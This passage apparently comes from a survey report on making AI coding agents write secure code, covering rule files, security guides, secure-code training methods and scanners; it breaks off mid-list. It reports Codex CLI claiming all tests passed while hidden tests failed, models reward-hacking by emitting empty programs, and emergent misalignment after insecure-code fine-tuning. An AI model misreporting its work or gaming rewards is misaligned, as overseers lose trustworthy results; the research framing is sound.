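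A skill is a package of guidance that the agent fetches only when it judges the guidance relevant, for example while writing a login. This saves space, but an agent that doesn't recognise a task as security-relevant may never fetch the security skill. Agents do seem to overlook such material. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how agents use the code around a task, found that only 9% of the agents' searches included a security concept, and that agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents without a reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

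An always-loaded rule avoids that problem, but agents may follow it less as a long session goes on. Dhuri also cites an analysis of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which agents complied less often as they wrote more functions. That finding was exploratory, and Dhuri's own test for this decline was inconclusive.

If two rules conflict, the agent has to choose between them. Dhuri gave four agents a 278-word rule file and a series of small programming tasks. One rule was that any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, must require a unique key, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. Another was to implement exactly what each task specified. Three agents followed the tasks, and their scores barely changed. The fourth, Codex CLI, required the key even where the tasks hadn't mentioned one, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Its reading was defensible,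 because the file also instructed agents to interpret anything ambiguous as strictly as the task allowed. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

### Turning an ASVS requirement into a rule

ASVS requires applications to limit users to the data items they have explicit permission to access (v5.0.0-8.2.2). An agent can't tell from this requirement who may see which data in the shop, so whoever writes the rule has to add that.

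The first step is to set the scope, here the folder with the pages that show invoices to customers. The instruction then gives the owner's answer in terms of the project's own database. The unsafe example should be code that an agent might plausibly write, so the parameterized query without an ownership condition is a better choice than something obviously wrong. The safe example adds the condition, and the last lines name a test that fails if somebody later removes it. In Cursor's format, the result could look like this:

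```markdown
---
description: Who may read invoices (OWASP ASVS v5.0.0-8.2.2)
globs: app/invoices/*.py
---
An invoice belongs to the customer in its customer_id column.
Only that customer may read it. No other role uses these pages.
If a task needs an exception, ask the owner before writing code.
```

Unsafe (any customer can read any invoice):
    db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,))

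Safe:
    db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (number, current_user.id))

Verify: run `pytest tests/test_invoice_access.py`. One test must log in
as customer 17, request an invoice of customer 18 and expect status 404.
```

The scope is the weakest part of this rule. If the owner later asks for a monthly email summary and the agent writes the code in `app/mail/`, the rule may not load, even though that code reads the same invoices. Path patterns suit rules about a language or framework better than rules about data. The two sentences about who may read an invoice should also go into a file that always loads.

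A vague rule such as "Follow security best practices" gives the agent much less to act on. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues found similar wording in real files, including one instruction that read only "Security concerns". Such a rule reminds the agent about security in every session and may well prompt it to parameterize a query. But the rule doesn't state that each invoice belongs to one customer or provide a way to check the result, so an agent could add a login and consider the rule satisfied.

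Even a specific rule isn't enforced just because it is in the file. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in controls, such as settings that block a command. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. A setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials", but not "Never commit secrets or tokens", because it would have to recognise a secret. Yan calls the file a "write-only channel" because the developer gets no feedback on which rules a control will enforce.

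Permission settings can't check whether a query has an ownership condition, so a test enforces the invoice rule. Turning rules into checks outside the model seems to help. ContextCov, a system Dhuri cites, does this automatically and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

### The main guides

Developers don't have to write the general rules from scratch. The main published guides differ in form and purpose:

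| Guide | Source | Format | Coverage | Link to standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF guide | Two OpenSSF working groups, August 2025 | Sample text to copy into any tool's rule file | Application code, packages, platforms, several languages | OWASP Top 10, ASVS, SAFECode |
| Project CodeGuard | Cisco, now the Coalition for Secure AI | Rules and skills, with converters for different tools | Cryptography, input, logins, deserialization and more | Guidance based on OWASP |
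| OWASP cheat sheet | OWASP | Advice for people who use agents | Risks of using agents, including tampered rule files | Refers to other OWASP guides |

OpenSSF advises developers to copy only the relevant parts of its sample text, because irrelevant instructions can lead to unnecessary or incorrect code that guards against attacks that can't happen. This fits Andročec's finding that agents added login packages to applications that had no users. OpenSSF also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because this made the results worse in some experiments.

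Some of the sample text is questionable. For C, OpenSSF recommends `strncpy` as a safer way to copy text, but `strncpy` leaves out the end marker if the text fills the available space, and a later function may then read past the end of that space. OpenSSF also instructs the model to "run or simulate" scanners and revise the code until it passes, but a simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what a scanner would report. OpenSSF bases its guide on expert opinion and published research, and has not published a test of whether the sample text makes code more secure.

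Project CodeGuard is more like a software product. Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and donated it in February 2026 to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026) explains that some rules, such as the ban on writing passwords into code, are always active, while agents fetch more specialised guidance as skills.

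OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* has a section on protecting rule files, since anyone who can change one can influence all the code the agent writes afterwards. The cheat sheet is not itself a rule set, and it deliberately leaves out general secure coding advice.

The cloud security company Wiz, the training company Secure Code Warrior and the industry body Cloud Security Alliance have also published rule sets or advice on writing them. OpenSSF cites Wiz in support of keeping instructions concise, specific and actionable.

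### What developers write

Most rule files contain little or nothing about security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files and labelled a random sample of 332 by hand. Only 14.8% of the sample had any security content, while 75.9% had instructions about testing. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues collected 12,110 `.cursorrules` files and analysed 65 Cursor rule files, including 14 in the newer format. About 4.4% of the instructions they coded concerned security or access control. The two security percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of files and the second is a share of instructions. The second also comes from a very small sample.

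Some of the security instructions are concrete, such as using prepared statements in the web framework Laravel to prevent SQL injection. A few files may make security worse, such as one that gave "banana" as the default value of the secret key for signing login tokens.

Some developers may deliberately leave security rules out of these files because they rely on a scanner or assume that the agent already knows the general rules. But the files also seldom contain project-specific access rules, which an agent can't know unless it is told.

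### Tests of rule files

Two studies of rule files, neither of which tested security, suggest that agents follow specific instructions but don't necessarily produce better results. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written rule files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by a model lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20% or more. Agents did follow instructions about tools, using the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found no measurable gain in correctness, whether the agent always received the file or only selected parts of the guidance.

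Three studies did test security guidance:

| Study | How the guidance reached the model | Measure | Without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuri | Always-loaded file | Confirmed bugs of eight types | 0 → 0 |
| | | Hidden functional tests passed | 98.2% → 90.9% |
| Project CodeGuard | On demand | Scanner alerts | 415 → 264 |
| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | On demand | Tasks that passed all security tests | 44.1% → 78.0% |
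| | | Tasks that passed all functional and security tests | 20.3% → 30.5% |

Dhuri's experiment is the only one of the three with an ordinary rule file. The file included rules on parameterized queries, salted password hashes and safe file paths. The four agents worked on up to 20 small web applications, and automatic checkers flagged 31 places in their code, all of them false alarms. With no bugs of these types to prevent, the file couldn't show a benefit. The applications had about 60 to 125 lines each, so the result has little bearing on harder tasks. The drop in functional test results came almost entirely from how Codex CLI applied the rule about unique keys.

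*Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, by Cisco employee thomas-bartlett, reports the CodeGuard result. GPT-5 answered 2,717 prompts twice, once with access to 22 CodeGuard rules and once without. With the rules, alerts fell on all three sets of prompts. The largest fall, 59%, was on a set from a university, so it is less likely that the gain came only from prompts Cisco had designed to match its rules.

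But the system prompt told the agent to check for relevant guidelines before writing code, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would consult them unprompted, or what the same rules would achieve in an always-loaded file. Most of the tasks involved a single file, and nobody tested whether the code worked. In thomas-bartlett's example, the rules led GPT-5 to replace Python's unsafe `pickle.loads` with JSON. This removes the weakness, but a program that still sends data in the `pickle` format would stop working, and a security scanner wouldn't report that.

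*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* gave agents requirements from its author's own security manual, which relates them to ASVS and other frameworks. The table shows its results on 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Security improved substantially. The number of tasks that passed everything rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance. The number that passed all functional tests fell from 25 to 20.

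The same study examined why fewer programs worked on BaxBench when the model had the requirements. Six programs failed functional tests that they had passed without the requirements. Four were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one required passwords of at least eight characters, the minimum in ASVS 5.0, while the test used `pass1`. The other two had real errors, such as a check that rejected every valid input. Some of the functional loss therefore comes from tests that conflict with the standard, and a user might prefer the stricter program.

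None of the three studies gave agents an always-loaded security file on real projects and then tested both function and security. A small pilot, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026), came close, but its files discouraged defensive checks. Over 36 tasks, the files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

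The evidence so far favours giving agents relevant guidance when they need it. It gives little reason to expect the same effect from pasting a long security file into every project.

### Keeping the rules current

An organisation such as CoSAI can maintain a rule on parameterized queries for everyone, but only an online shop itself can maintain the rule on who may read its invoices. In both cases, somebody has to update the project's copy. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues found that 67.3% of `.cursorrules` files never changed after they were created, mostly in small projects with one maintainer. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who excluded projects with fewer than five GitHub stars, found that most files changed at least once. But developers mainly added text and rarely deleted any, so outdated rules can remain beside new ones.

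Outdated rules matter because agents tend to follow them. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, even though the project's code had changed. Suppose the shop hires a bookkeeper who needs access to the invoice pages. The old rule still excludes every other role, so an agent may lock the bookkeeper out again the next time it edits those pages.

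Xu and Wu found that one added sentence made the agents follow the existing code in most cases. This may work well for naming conventions, but it would be a poor general remedy for security rules, because the agent would follow the joined queries on the shop's twelve older pages instead of the rule against them. It is safer for the agent to point out the conflict and ask.

OWASP recommends reviewing changes to rule files as carefully as changes to the system that builds and releases the software. It also advises against letting an agent change its own rules without the developer's explicit approval. The shop's owner can't review code but can approve a sentence such as "The bookkeeper may read all invoices", so the agent should propose the change in similarly plain language.

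### Missing defaults and missing facts

Cisco says CodeGuard's original goal was to make secure AI coding "the default, not an afterthought". But a default requirement applies even when nobody has stated it, and someone who installs a rule about parameterized queries has stated that requirement. If an agent parameterizes its queries only when the rule is present, the requirement isn't yet a default for that agent.

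The agent's vendor could change this by supplying the rules already switched on. They would then be a default for the shop's owner, who wouldn't need to know they existed, whether they came from a file or from the model's training. A guide that each user has to find and copy isn't a default. The rule about who may read an invoice would still have to come from the owner or the project.

Developers can check whether an agent follows a rule by default by deleting the rule and repeating the same request several times. If the agent still parameterizes every query, the rule requiring this was probably unnecessary, and removing it leaves one less instruction to conflict with others. If they delete the rule on invoice ownership, the agent should ask who may open an invoice before it writes the invoice page.

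## Training models to write secure code

Training is the most direct way to make security a default for coding agents. An agent that parameterizes every query without a rule file requiring it has learned to do so in training. However, ordinary training does little to make the code an agent writes more secure.

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text that includes public code. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) points out that this collection inevitably contains a lot of unsafe code. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, using examples that rarely involve security. *ProSec* (Xu, Su et al., 2024) found that only about 0.7% of a standard set of such examples could trigger a catalogued weakness. In tests by He and colleagues, the small model StarCoder-1B wrote secure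 code 55.6% of the time before ordinary instruction training and 62.9% afterwards.

Developers also reward models for code that passes tests, but most tests check only normal use. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even an attack produces the same output from a safe program and an unsafe one. The safe program rejects a forbidden file path immediately, while the unsafe one tries to open the file and fails. Both return nothing and exit normally.

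The effect on training is easy to calculate for a common method of reinforcement learning, which Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, also use. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive:

```text
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Suppose a model writes the shop's invoice page four times, twice with a parameterized query and twice with a query built by joining strings. All four pages display invoice 1042, so all four get a reward of 1. Because no page scores above the average, the model learns nothing about which query to use. If a security check reduces the reward for the pages with joined queries to 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the safe pages have an advantage of +1 and the unsafe pages have an advantage of −1.

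More capable models don't necessarily write more secure code. Patir and colleagues compared 42 model configurations and found that neither larger size nor specialised training on code reliably raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

### Learning from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code

The early methods used real security fixes, which provide two versions of the same function that differ mainly in the weakness. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which doesn't change the model itself. It learns two prefixes, which are short sequences of numerical vectors that the model processes before the prompt. One steers the model toward secure code and the other toward unsafe code. A prefix works somewhat like an instruction, but training can adjust it in very small steps because it isn't made of words.

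He and Vechev trained the prefixes on 720 pairs of functions and kept another 83 for validation. A mask, m_t, is 1 for tokens that the fix changed and 0 for the rest. Training minimises this loss:

```text
L    = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

L_LM = - Σ m_t × log P(x_t | c)
L_CT = - Σ m_t × log [ P(x_t | c) / (P(x_t | c) + P(x_t | not c)) ]
L_KL =   Σ (1 - m_t) × KL( P(· | c) || P(·) )
```

P(x_t | c) is the probability of the next token, given the code so far and the prefix c. L_LM makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix. L_CT raises their probability under that prefix relative to the other one. For example, if a safe token has a probability of 0.6 under the secure prefix and 0.2 under the unsafe one, the fraction in L_CT is 0.75, and training moves it toward 1. L_KL keeps predictions for the unchanged code close to those of the original model, to preserve the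 model's ability to write working code. The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance among the three terms.

The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the unsafe prefix lowered it to 36.8%. He and Vechev report that the model did about as well as before on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with functional tests.

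SafeCoder, the method in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, changes the model's own parameters. Each security example consists of an instruction and two programs, such as one that creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and one that creates a 1,024-bit key, which is too short. Two losses apply to the tokens that differ:

```text
L_sec = - Σ m_t × log P(token of the safe program)
L_vul = - Σ m_t × log (1 - P(token of the unsafe program))
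```

The loss term L_sec makes the safe tokens more likely, and the loss term L_vul makes the unsafe ones less likely. SafeCoder mixes the secure and vulnerable code examples with ordinary instruction data so that the model keeps its other skills.

CodeLlama-7B trained with SafeCoder wrote secure code in 91.2% of attempts across 60 scenarios, compared with 66.6% after ordinary instruction training alone. Its HumanEval score fell slightly, from 36.8% to 35.9%. But on weaknesses missing from the training data, its security score rose only from 49.3% to 50.4%, and He and colleagues found no significant improvement on such weaknesses across four models. SVEN and SafeCoder have both since scored lower in a stricter re-evaluation.

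If every weakness needs its own examples, it is hard to find enough real fixes. He et al. searched more than 145 million changes to public projects and found only 465 usable examples.

### Synthetic pairs and preference training

ProSec creates its own examples. A language model combines an ordinary programming task with a CWE entry to make a new task that is likely to provoke that weakness. The model under training attempts the task, and a static analyzer picks out the insecure answers. The same model then receives each insecure answer with a description of the problem and tries to fix the code. Xu and colleagues found that models could fix these mistakes even though they had made them when given only the task. This fits the evidence from security reminders that models often omit defences they are able to write.

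Each repaired program becomes the preferred answer, y_w, and its insecure original the rejected answer, y_l. The loss for one pair is:

```text
L = - log σ( (β / |y_w|) × log P(y_w) - (β / |y_l|) × log P(y_l) - γ )
```

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by the length of each answer, |y|, gives an average per token, so being short gives an answer no advantage. The loss becomes small once the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one by a margin that β and γ determine.

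Training only on these pairs would teach the model to add defences everywhere. For example, code that makes text safe for a web page would distort the output of a program that prints to a terminal. Xu and colleagues therefore add companion pairs, in which the preferred answer to an ordinary task is a program without extra defences. Using too few of these pairs made the model's code more secure but much less functional. With a tenth of them, 5.9% of the trained model's programs had a detected weakness and its functional score was 15.3%. With seven tenths, the figures were 25.6% and 45.1%.

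In the main experiment, ProSec reduced the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that were vulnerable from 52.0% to 26.0% on 694 tasks from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. Training the same model on SafeCoder's data reduced it to 40.3%. With ProSec, the model's average score on a multilingual version of HumanEval rose from 24.9% to 29.0%, so Xu and colleagues found no loss in its ability to write working code.

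### Reinforcement learning and the empty program

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each new program that the model writes. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses one of the simplest:

```text
R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec
```

The functional reward, R_func, depends on how far the program gets, from valid syntax to passing all the tests. The security reward, R_sec, depends on a static scanner, so a useless program can still earn the full 0.4 for security. In a pilot with 20 prompts, every program from all four versions of the model passed the scanner, but only one passed any functional test. The pilot therefore gives no evidence of a security gain.

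PurpCode's first stage teaches the model security rules. The model answers with access to security guidelines and hints about the relevant weakness. For a program that reads YAML, the hint might be to use `yaml.safe_load`, the Python counterpart of the safe call that Kimi-K3 missed in its Java task. Liu and colleagues keep the answers that pass their checks and train the model to produce the same reasoning without the hints.

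In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, Liu and colleagues noticed that models learned to write no code at all, since an empty answer has no weaknesses. They changed the reward for secure coding tasks to:

```text
1     if the answer contains code and the analyzer finds no problem
0.8   if the answer is a refusal without code
0     if the code is insecure
```

Refusals receive some reward because the model should turn down malicious requests. But under this reward alone, a model that would write secure code less than 80% of the time gets more reward by refusing. To counter this, the training also includes ordinary programming tasks and harmless questions about security.

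Liu and colleagues tested each stage on Qwen2.5-14B. On CyberSecEval, the model's share of secure code rose from 64.9% to 68.2% after the rule stage and to 76.6% after reinforcement learning. Its ability to write working code changed little, rising from 79.9% to 82.4% on HumanEval+ and falling from 68.5% to 66.4% on MBPP+, another set of short Python tasks. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

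The security gain may be smaller than it looks. The same analyzer, Amazon's CodeGuru, supplied the security reward in training and graded the model on CyberSecEval. On CWEval, where a program must pass functional tests as well as security checks, the model improved only from 48% to 52%. All the models also received a system prompt with general safety guidelines, so these figures don't show what the trained model does when the prompt doesn't mention safety.

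SecCoderX, which Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, published in February 2026, replaces the analyzer with a second language model that they trained to detect vulnerabilities. The detector receives each program together with the weakness that the task was designed to provoke. The full reward is:

```text
r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)
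```

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| r_fmt | 1 if the answer marks its code correctly, otherwise 0 |
| r_vul | 2 if the detector finds the code safe, otherwise 0 |
| r_len | 1 if the code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original model's answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, otherwise −2 |
| r_ast | 0 to 1, depending on how closely the code's structure matches the original model's answer |

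A correctly marked but empty program gets 3 from r_fmt and r_vul combined because the detector finds it safe, while an insecure program gets only 1. The length and similarity terms reverse that order. The empty program's length score is −2 and its similarity of 0 contributes −4, so its total is 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. An insecure program of the right length gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and a secure program of the right length with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6.

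SecCoderX never runs the code during training. It instead assumes that a program still works if it resembles what the original model would have written, which is reasonable when the repair adds a condition to a query but less so when safe code needs a different structure. The detector is also imprecise, since about 41% of the programs it flagged across four test sets were secure.

Wu, Du and colleagues compared SecCoderX with its predecessors on three models. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval. The last column scores each secure program by how well it works and gives insecure programs zero. A language model judged how well programs worked on CyberSecEval, while CWEval used tests.

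| Training | Secure | Works | Secure, weighted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative. The three models gained between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points on the combined measure. These gains are modest, but SafeCoder and ProSec both lowered the combined measure on every model.

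Other evidence on the older methods is mixed. When Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder to Qwen2.5-14B, its HumanEval+ score fell from 79.9% to 48.8%, and it answered only 23% of a set of harmless questions, compared with 87% before. ProSec did much better in their tests, raising the same model's CWEval score from 48% to 56% without hurting its general coding ability. SafeCoder therefore seems to impair newer models' ability to write working code, while ProSec's effect on that ability seems to depend on the model and how researchers apply it.

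### Editing a finished model

Model editing directly changes a small part of a trained model. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each edit pairs the start of a function with a secure continuation, and the editing method adjusts selected parameters to make that continuation more likely. One method, UltraEdit, applied 710 edits in 50 to 100 seconds.

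Editing a model can make its code much more secure, but it can also have large side effects. DINM, an editing method, raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's average share of secure code from 67.7% to 79.2% on the types of weakness the edits covered, but lowered its HumanEval score from 38.1% to 24.0% at the most predictable setting. Results on other types of weakness were uneven. On these, another method, UltraEdit, raised CodeGen-6B's security score from 49.8% to 65.3% but left LLaMA-3.1-8B's almost unchanged.

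Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose a repair called SafeEdit, which trains the edited model on ordinary programming tasks with this loss:

```text
L = L_std + μ × ‖θ_edit - θ*_edit‖²
```

L_std is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second term penalises moving the edited parameters, θ_edit, away from their values just after editing, θ*_edit. This lets the model recover general skills without undoing the security edits.

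LLaMA-3.1-8B's HumanEval score rose from 38.1% to 45.7%, probably because the extra training was on programming. The score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a stronger model, fell from 82.7% to 74.1%. On CodeGuard+, which tests whether programs both work and are secure, SafeEdit raised the share that passed both tests for all eight models. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, that share rose from 45.9% to 52.9%.

### What developers disclose

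These training experiments used models with 350 million to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short programs. The leading developers have much larger models and say little about how they train them to write secure code.

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on tests and risks, with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and OpenAI's addendum for its coding model GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) both cover requests for malicious code, the models' hacking abilities, and prompt injection, in which an attacker has put instructions in text that an agent reads. Neither reports how often the models write vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests, or which secure coding standard, if any, guided their training.

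Meta disclosed more in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reported that larger Llama models produced more insecure code in its tests. OpenAI has published a general method, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety rules and practises reasoning about them. PurpCode adapts this method to secure coding, but customers can't tell from OpenAI's publication of the method whether its own models learned rules about SQL injection or access control.

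A measure such as the functional-and-secure rate on requests that don't mention security would be more useful to the shop's owner than a malware refusal rate. It would also let outsiders see whether a new version had improved. A score for finding vulnerabilities is a poor substitute, because agents often fail to apply defences they can explain.

### Models trained to write insecure code

Training a model to write insecure code has produced unexpected evidence about security as an unstated norm. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied vulnerable code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no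 misaligned answers to these questions.

Another copy of the model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The effect depended on whether the code matched what the user had asked for.

One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o already associated giving users vulnerable code without warning with harming or deceiving them, so training on thousands of such examples reinforced a general tendency toward harmful behaviour. If so, the model had learned from human writing that an ordinary request for code includes a request for reasonably safe code, which is similar to the premise of the argument for default requirements.

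The experiment doesn't prove that such a requirement exists. A model's associations may reflect how people write about sabotage more than what users want from a web page. In the examples, the assistant also repeatedly supplied vulnerable code without a warning, which looks more like malice than forgetting an ownership check does. The effect isn't specific to security either, since Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment with number sequences that have sinister associations. Finally, a model can absorb a norm without following it in its work, as the low rates of secure code on unprompted tasks show.

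SafeCoder and ProSec train models to avoid the vulnerable programs they are shown, whereas Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate them. Developers who want to train a model to produce vulnerable code for teaching or testing should state that purpose in the request.

### Training compared with prompting

Training helps the shop's owner, who would never think to add a security reminder. It can also save work on each request. Xu and colleagues had a model without ProSec training revise its code whenever an analyzer found a problem, and it needed up to five revisions to come close to the security of the ProSec-trained version.

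The drawback of training is that the developer sets one security standard for every user. PurpCode, by Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a request for a Python function that sends an email, with the instruction "Ensure security measures are not considered." The model refuses. That would be right if the function were going into a public website, but the user may only want to test a mail server on their own laptop. A default requirement should let the user waive security in that case. When the standard is set by a prompt instead, the user can change it by editing a sentence.

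A prompt or rule file is also easier to update. When OWASP revises ASVS, a project can change its rules the same day, but a trained habit remains until the developer retrains the model. Model editing is fast enough for such updates, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which users of closed models don't have. Each round of edits also risks damaging the model's other skills.

Training can't teach an agent access rules if the reward depends only on the code, because identical code can be right for one project and wrong for another, as with the shop and the town council. Such training is better suited to parameterized queries and safe ways of loading data, which are right almost everywhere. To teach access rules, a developer would have to reward the agent for finding the project's policy or asking the owner.

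The security standard can still depend on the request. ProSec's companion pairs teach a model to leave out a defence where it doesn't belong, and GPT-4o evidently treated the same code differently when it was for a class. A developer could therefore train on matched requests, such as an invoice page for real customers, the same page as an exercise in SQL injection, and a private script whose owner has waived security. The developer would reward the response that suits each request rather than the most heavily protected code.

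## Scanners as an acceptance test

Even a well-trained model will sometimes insert a visitor's input directly into a database command, so its code needs checking before it goes online. An acceptance gate is a check that code must pass before it is merged or delivered. Static scanners are obvious candidates for this check because they are inexpensive, don't need to run the program, and link each alert to a line of code and a rule.

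### Matching patterns and tracing input

A scanner first parses the program into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of each statement fit together. For the query on the shop's original invoice page, the tree looks roughly like this:

```text
db.execute( )
└── +
    ├── +
    │   ├── "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '"
    │   └── number
    └── "'"
```

The simplest scanners search the tree for shapes that usually mean trouble. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, describe two that work this way. Bandit runs a set of security checks over the tree of a Python program, and Semgrep applies rules that people write much like ordinary code. An invented Semgrep rule for the invoice page could contain these lines:

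```yaml
pattern: $DB.execute($TEXT + $VALUE)
message: Pass values to the database separately from the command.
```

The names with dollar signs match anything, so the rule catches the joined query whatever the variables are called. It also flags a query that joins two fixed pieces of text, even though no visitor can influence them. It misses the original mistake if the agent joins the text on one line and passes the result to the database on the next.

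More advanced scanners, such as CodeQL, trace data through the program. They start from a list of sources, where outside input enters, and a list of sinks, where such input is dangerous:

```text
source   number = request.args["number"]
         "SELECT ... WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
sink     db.execute(...)
```

The scanner marks the number as untrusted at the source, follows it through every assignment and function call, and raises an alert if it reaches the command text of `db.execute`. On the parameterized page, the number reaches the database as a separate value, so the scanner raises no alert. The results depend on the scanner's lists. If the shop also accepts invoice numbers through a barcode library missing from the list of sources, the scanner won't treat those numbers as untrusted. Lunghi and colleagues cite research in which fixed lists caused both missed flaws and false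 alarms, even in a mature tool.

Neither method has a rule for the missing ownership check, which is a design decision. The shop could write its own rule, for example that every query on the invoice table in the customer pages must mention `customer_id`. A scanner would enforce that rule reliably, but somebody would first have to decide who may read an invoice.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers measure how well a scanner separates insecure code from secure code. Suppose an agent writes 100 working programs, 40 of them insecure. The scanner flags 30 programs, and 18 of those are insecure.

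```text
recall    = flagged and insecure / all insecure = 18 / 40 = 45%
precision = flagged and insecure / all flagged  = 18 / 30 = 60%
```

The scanner's precision of 60% means little without the overall share of insecure programs, because picking 30 programs at random would already give a precision of about 40%. A gate that rejects everything the scanner flags turns away 12 sound programs and lets 70 programs through, of which 22 are insecure. A program that passes the gate therefore has a 31% chance of being insecure, compared with 40% without the gate.

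### Other kinds of check

Products often combine static scanners with other checks, which find different things. The last two columns are rough judgements about the invoice page.

| Check | What it examines | Joined query | Missing ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | The program's own code | Usually found | No general rule |
| Dependency scanner | Packages, against a list of known vulnerabilities | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
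| Secret scanner | Text that looks like a password or key | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Dynamic test | The running program's replies to requests | Found if the test tries a quote | Found only with two accounts and a rule about who owns what |
| Review by a second model | The code and anything else it receives | Usually found | May notice the gap but can't settle the policy |

Of these, only review by a second model might question the ownership rule without special preparation. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers this kind of mistake, where software breaks implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

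*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) measured how much a reviewing model helps repair generated code. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 prompts covering nine weaknesses. A model acting as reviewer listed the problems it saw, the pipeline added background such as examples of real attacks, and the model that wrote the code revised it. Alerts from CodeQL and Bandit fell by 42% on average. The drop was 57% when the model revising the code also received the scanners' alerts.

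The model with the cleanest first drafts, Claude Opus 4.8, gained least, with reductions of 9% and 29%. Depending on the model and setup, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of alert that the first draft hadn't triggered. The extra gain from the scanners' alerts is hard to interpret, because the same two scanners supplied the alerts and then counted how many remained. Surikov also didn't measure whether the revised programs still worked.

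### What models do with alerts

Lunghi and colleagues avoided both problems in a study from November 2026. They asked whether alerts help a model write secure code, and they judged security independently of the scanners that guided the model.

In their main method, Steering, Semgrep checks the code each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. A variant called Comment inserts the alert into the code as a comment instead. The researchers compared Steering and Comment with FDSP and PromSec, two older methods that use a scanner to revise whole programs, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner.

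They tested three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The three Python benchmarks differ in how well alerts match real problems:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with functional and security tests, and many of its weaknesses have no pattern for a scanner to match.
- BaxBench contributed 84 server applications, which the researchers attacked while they were running.
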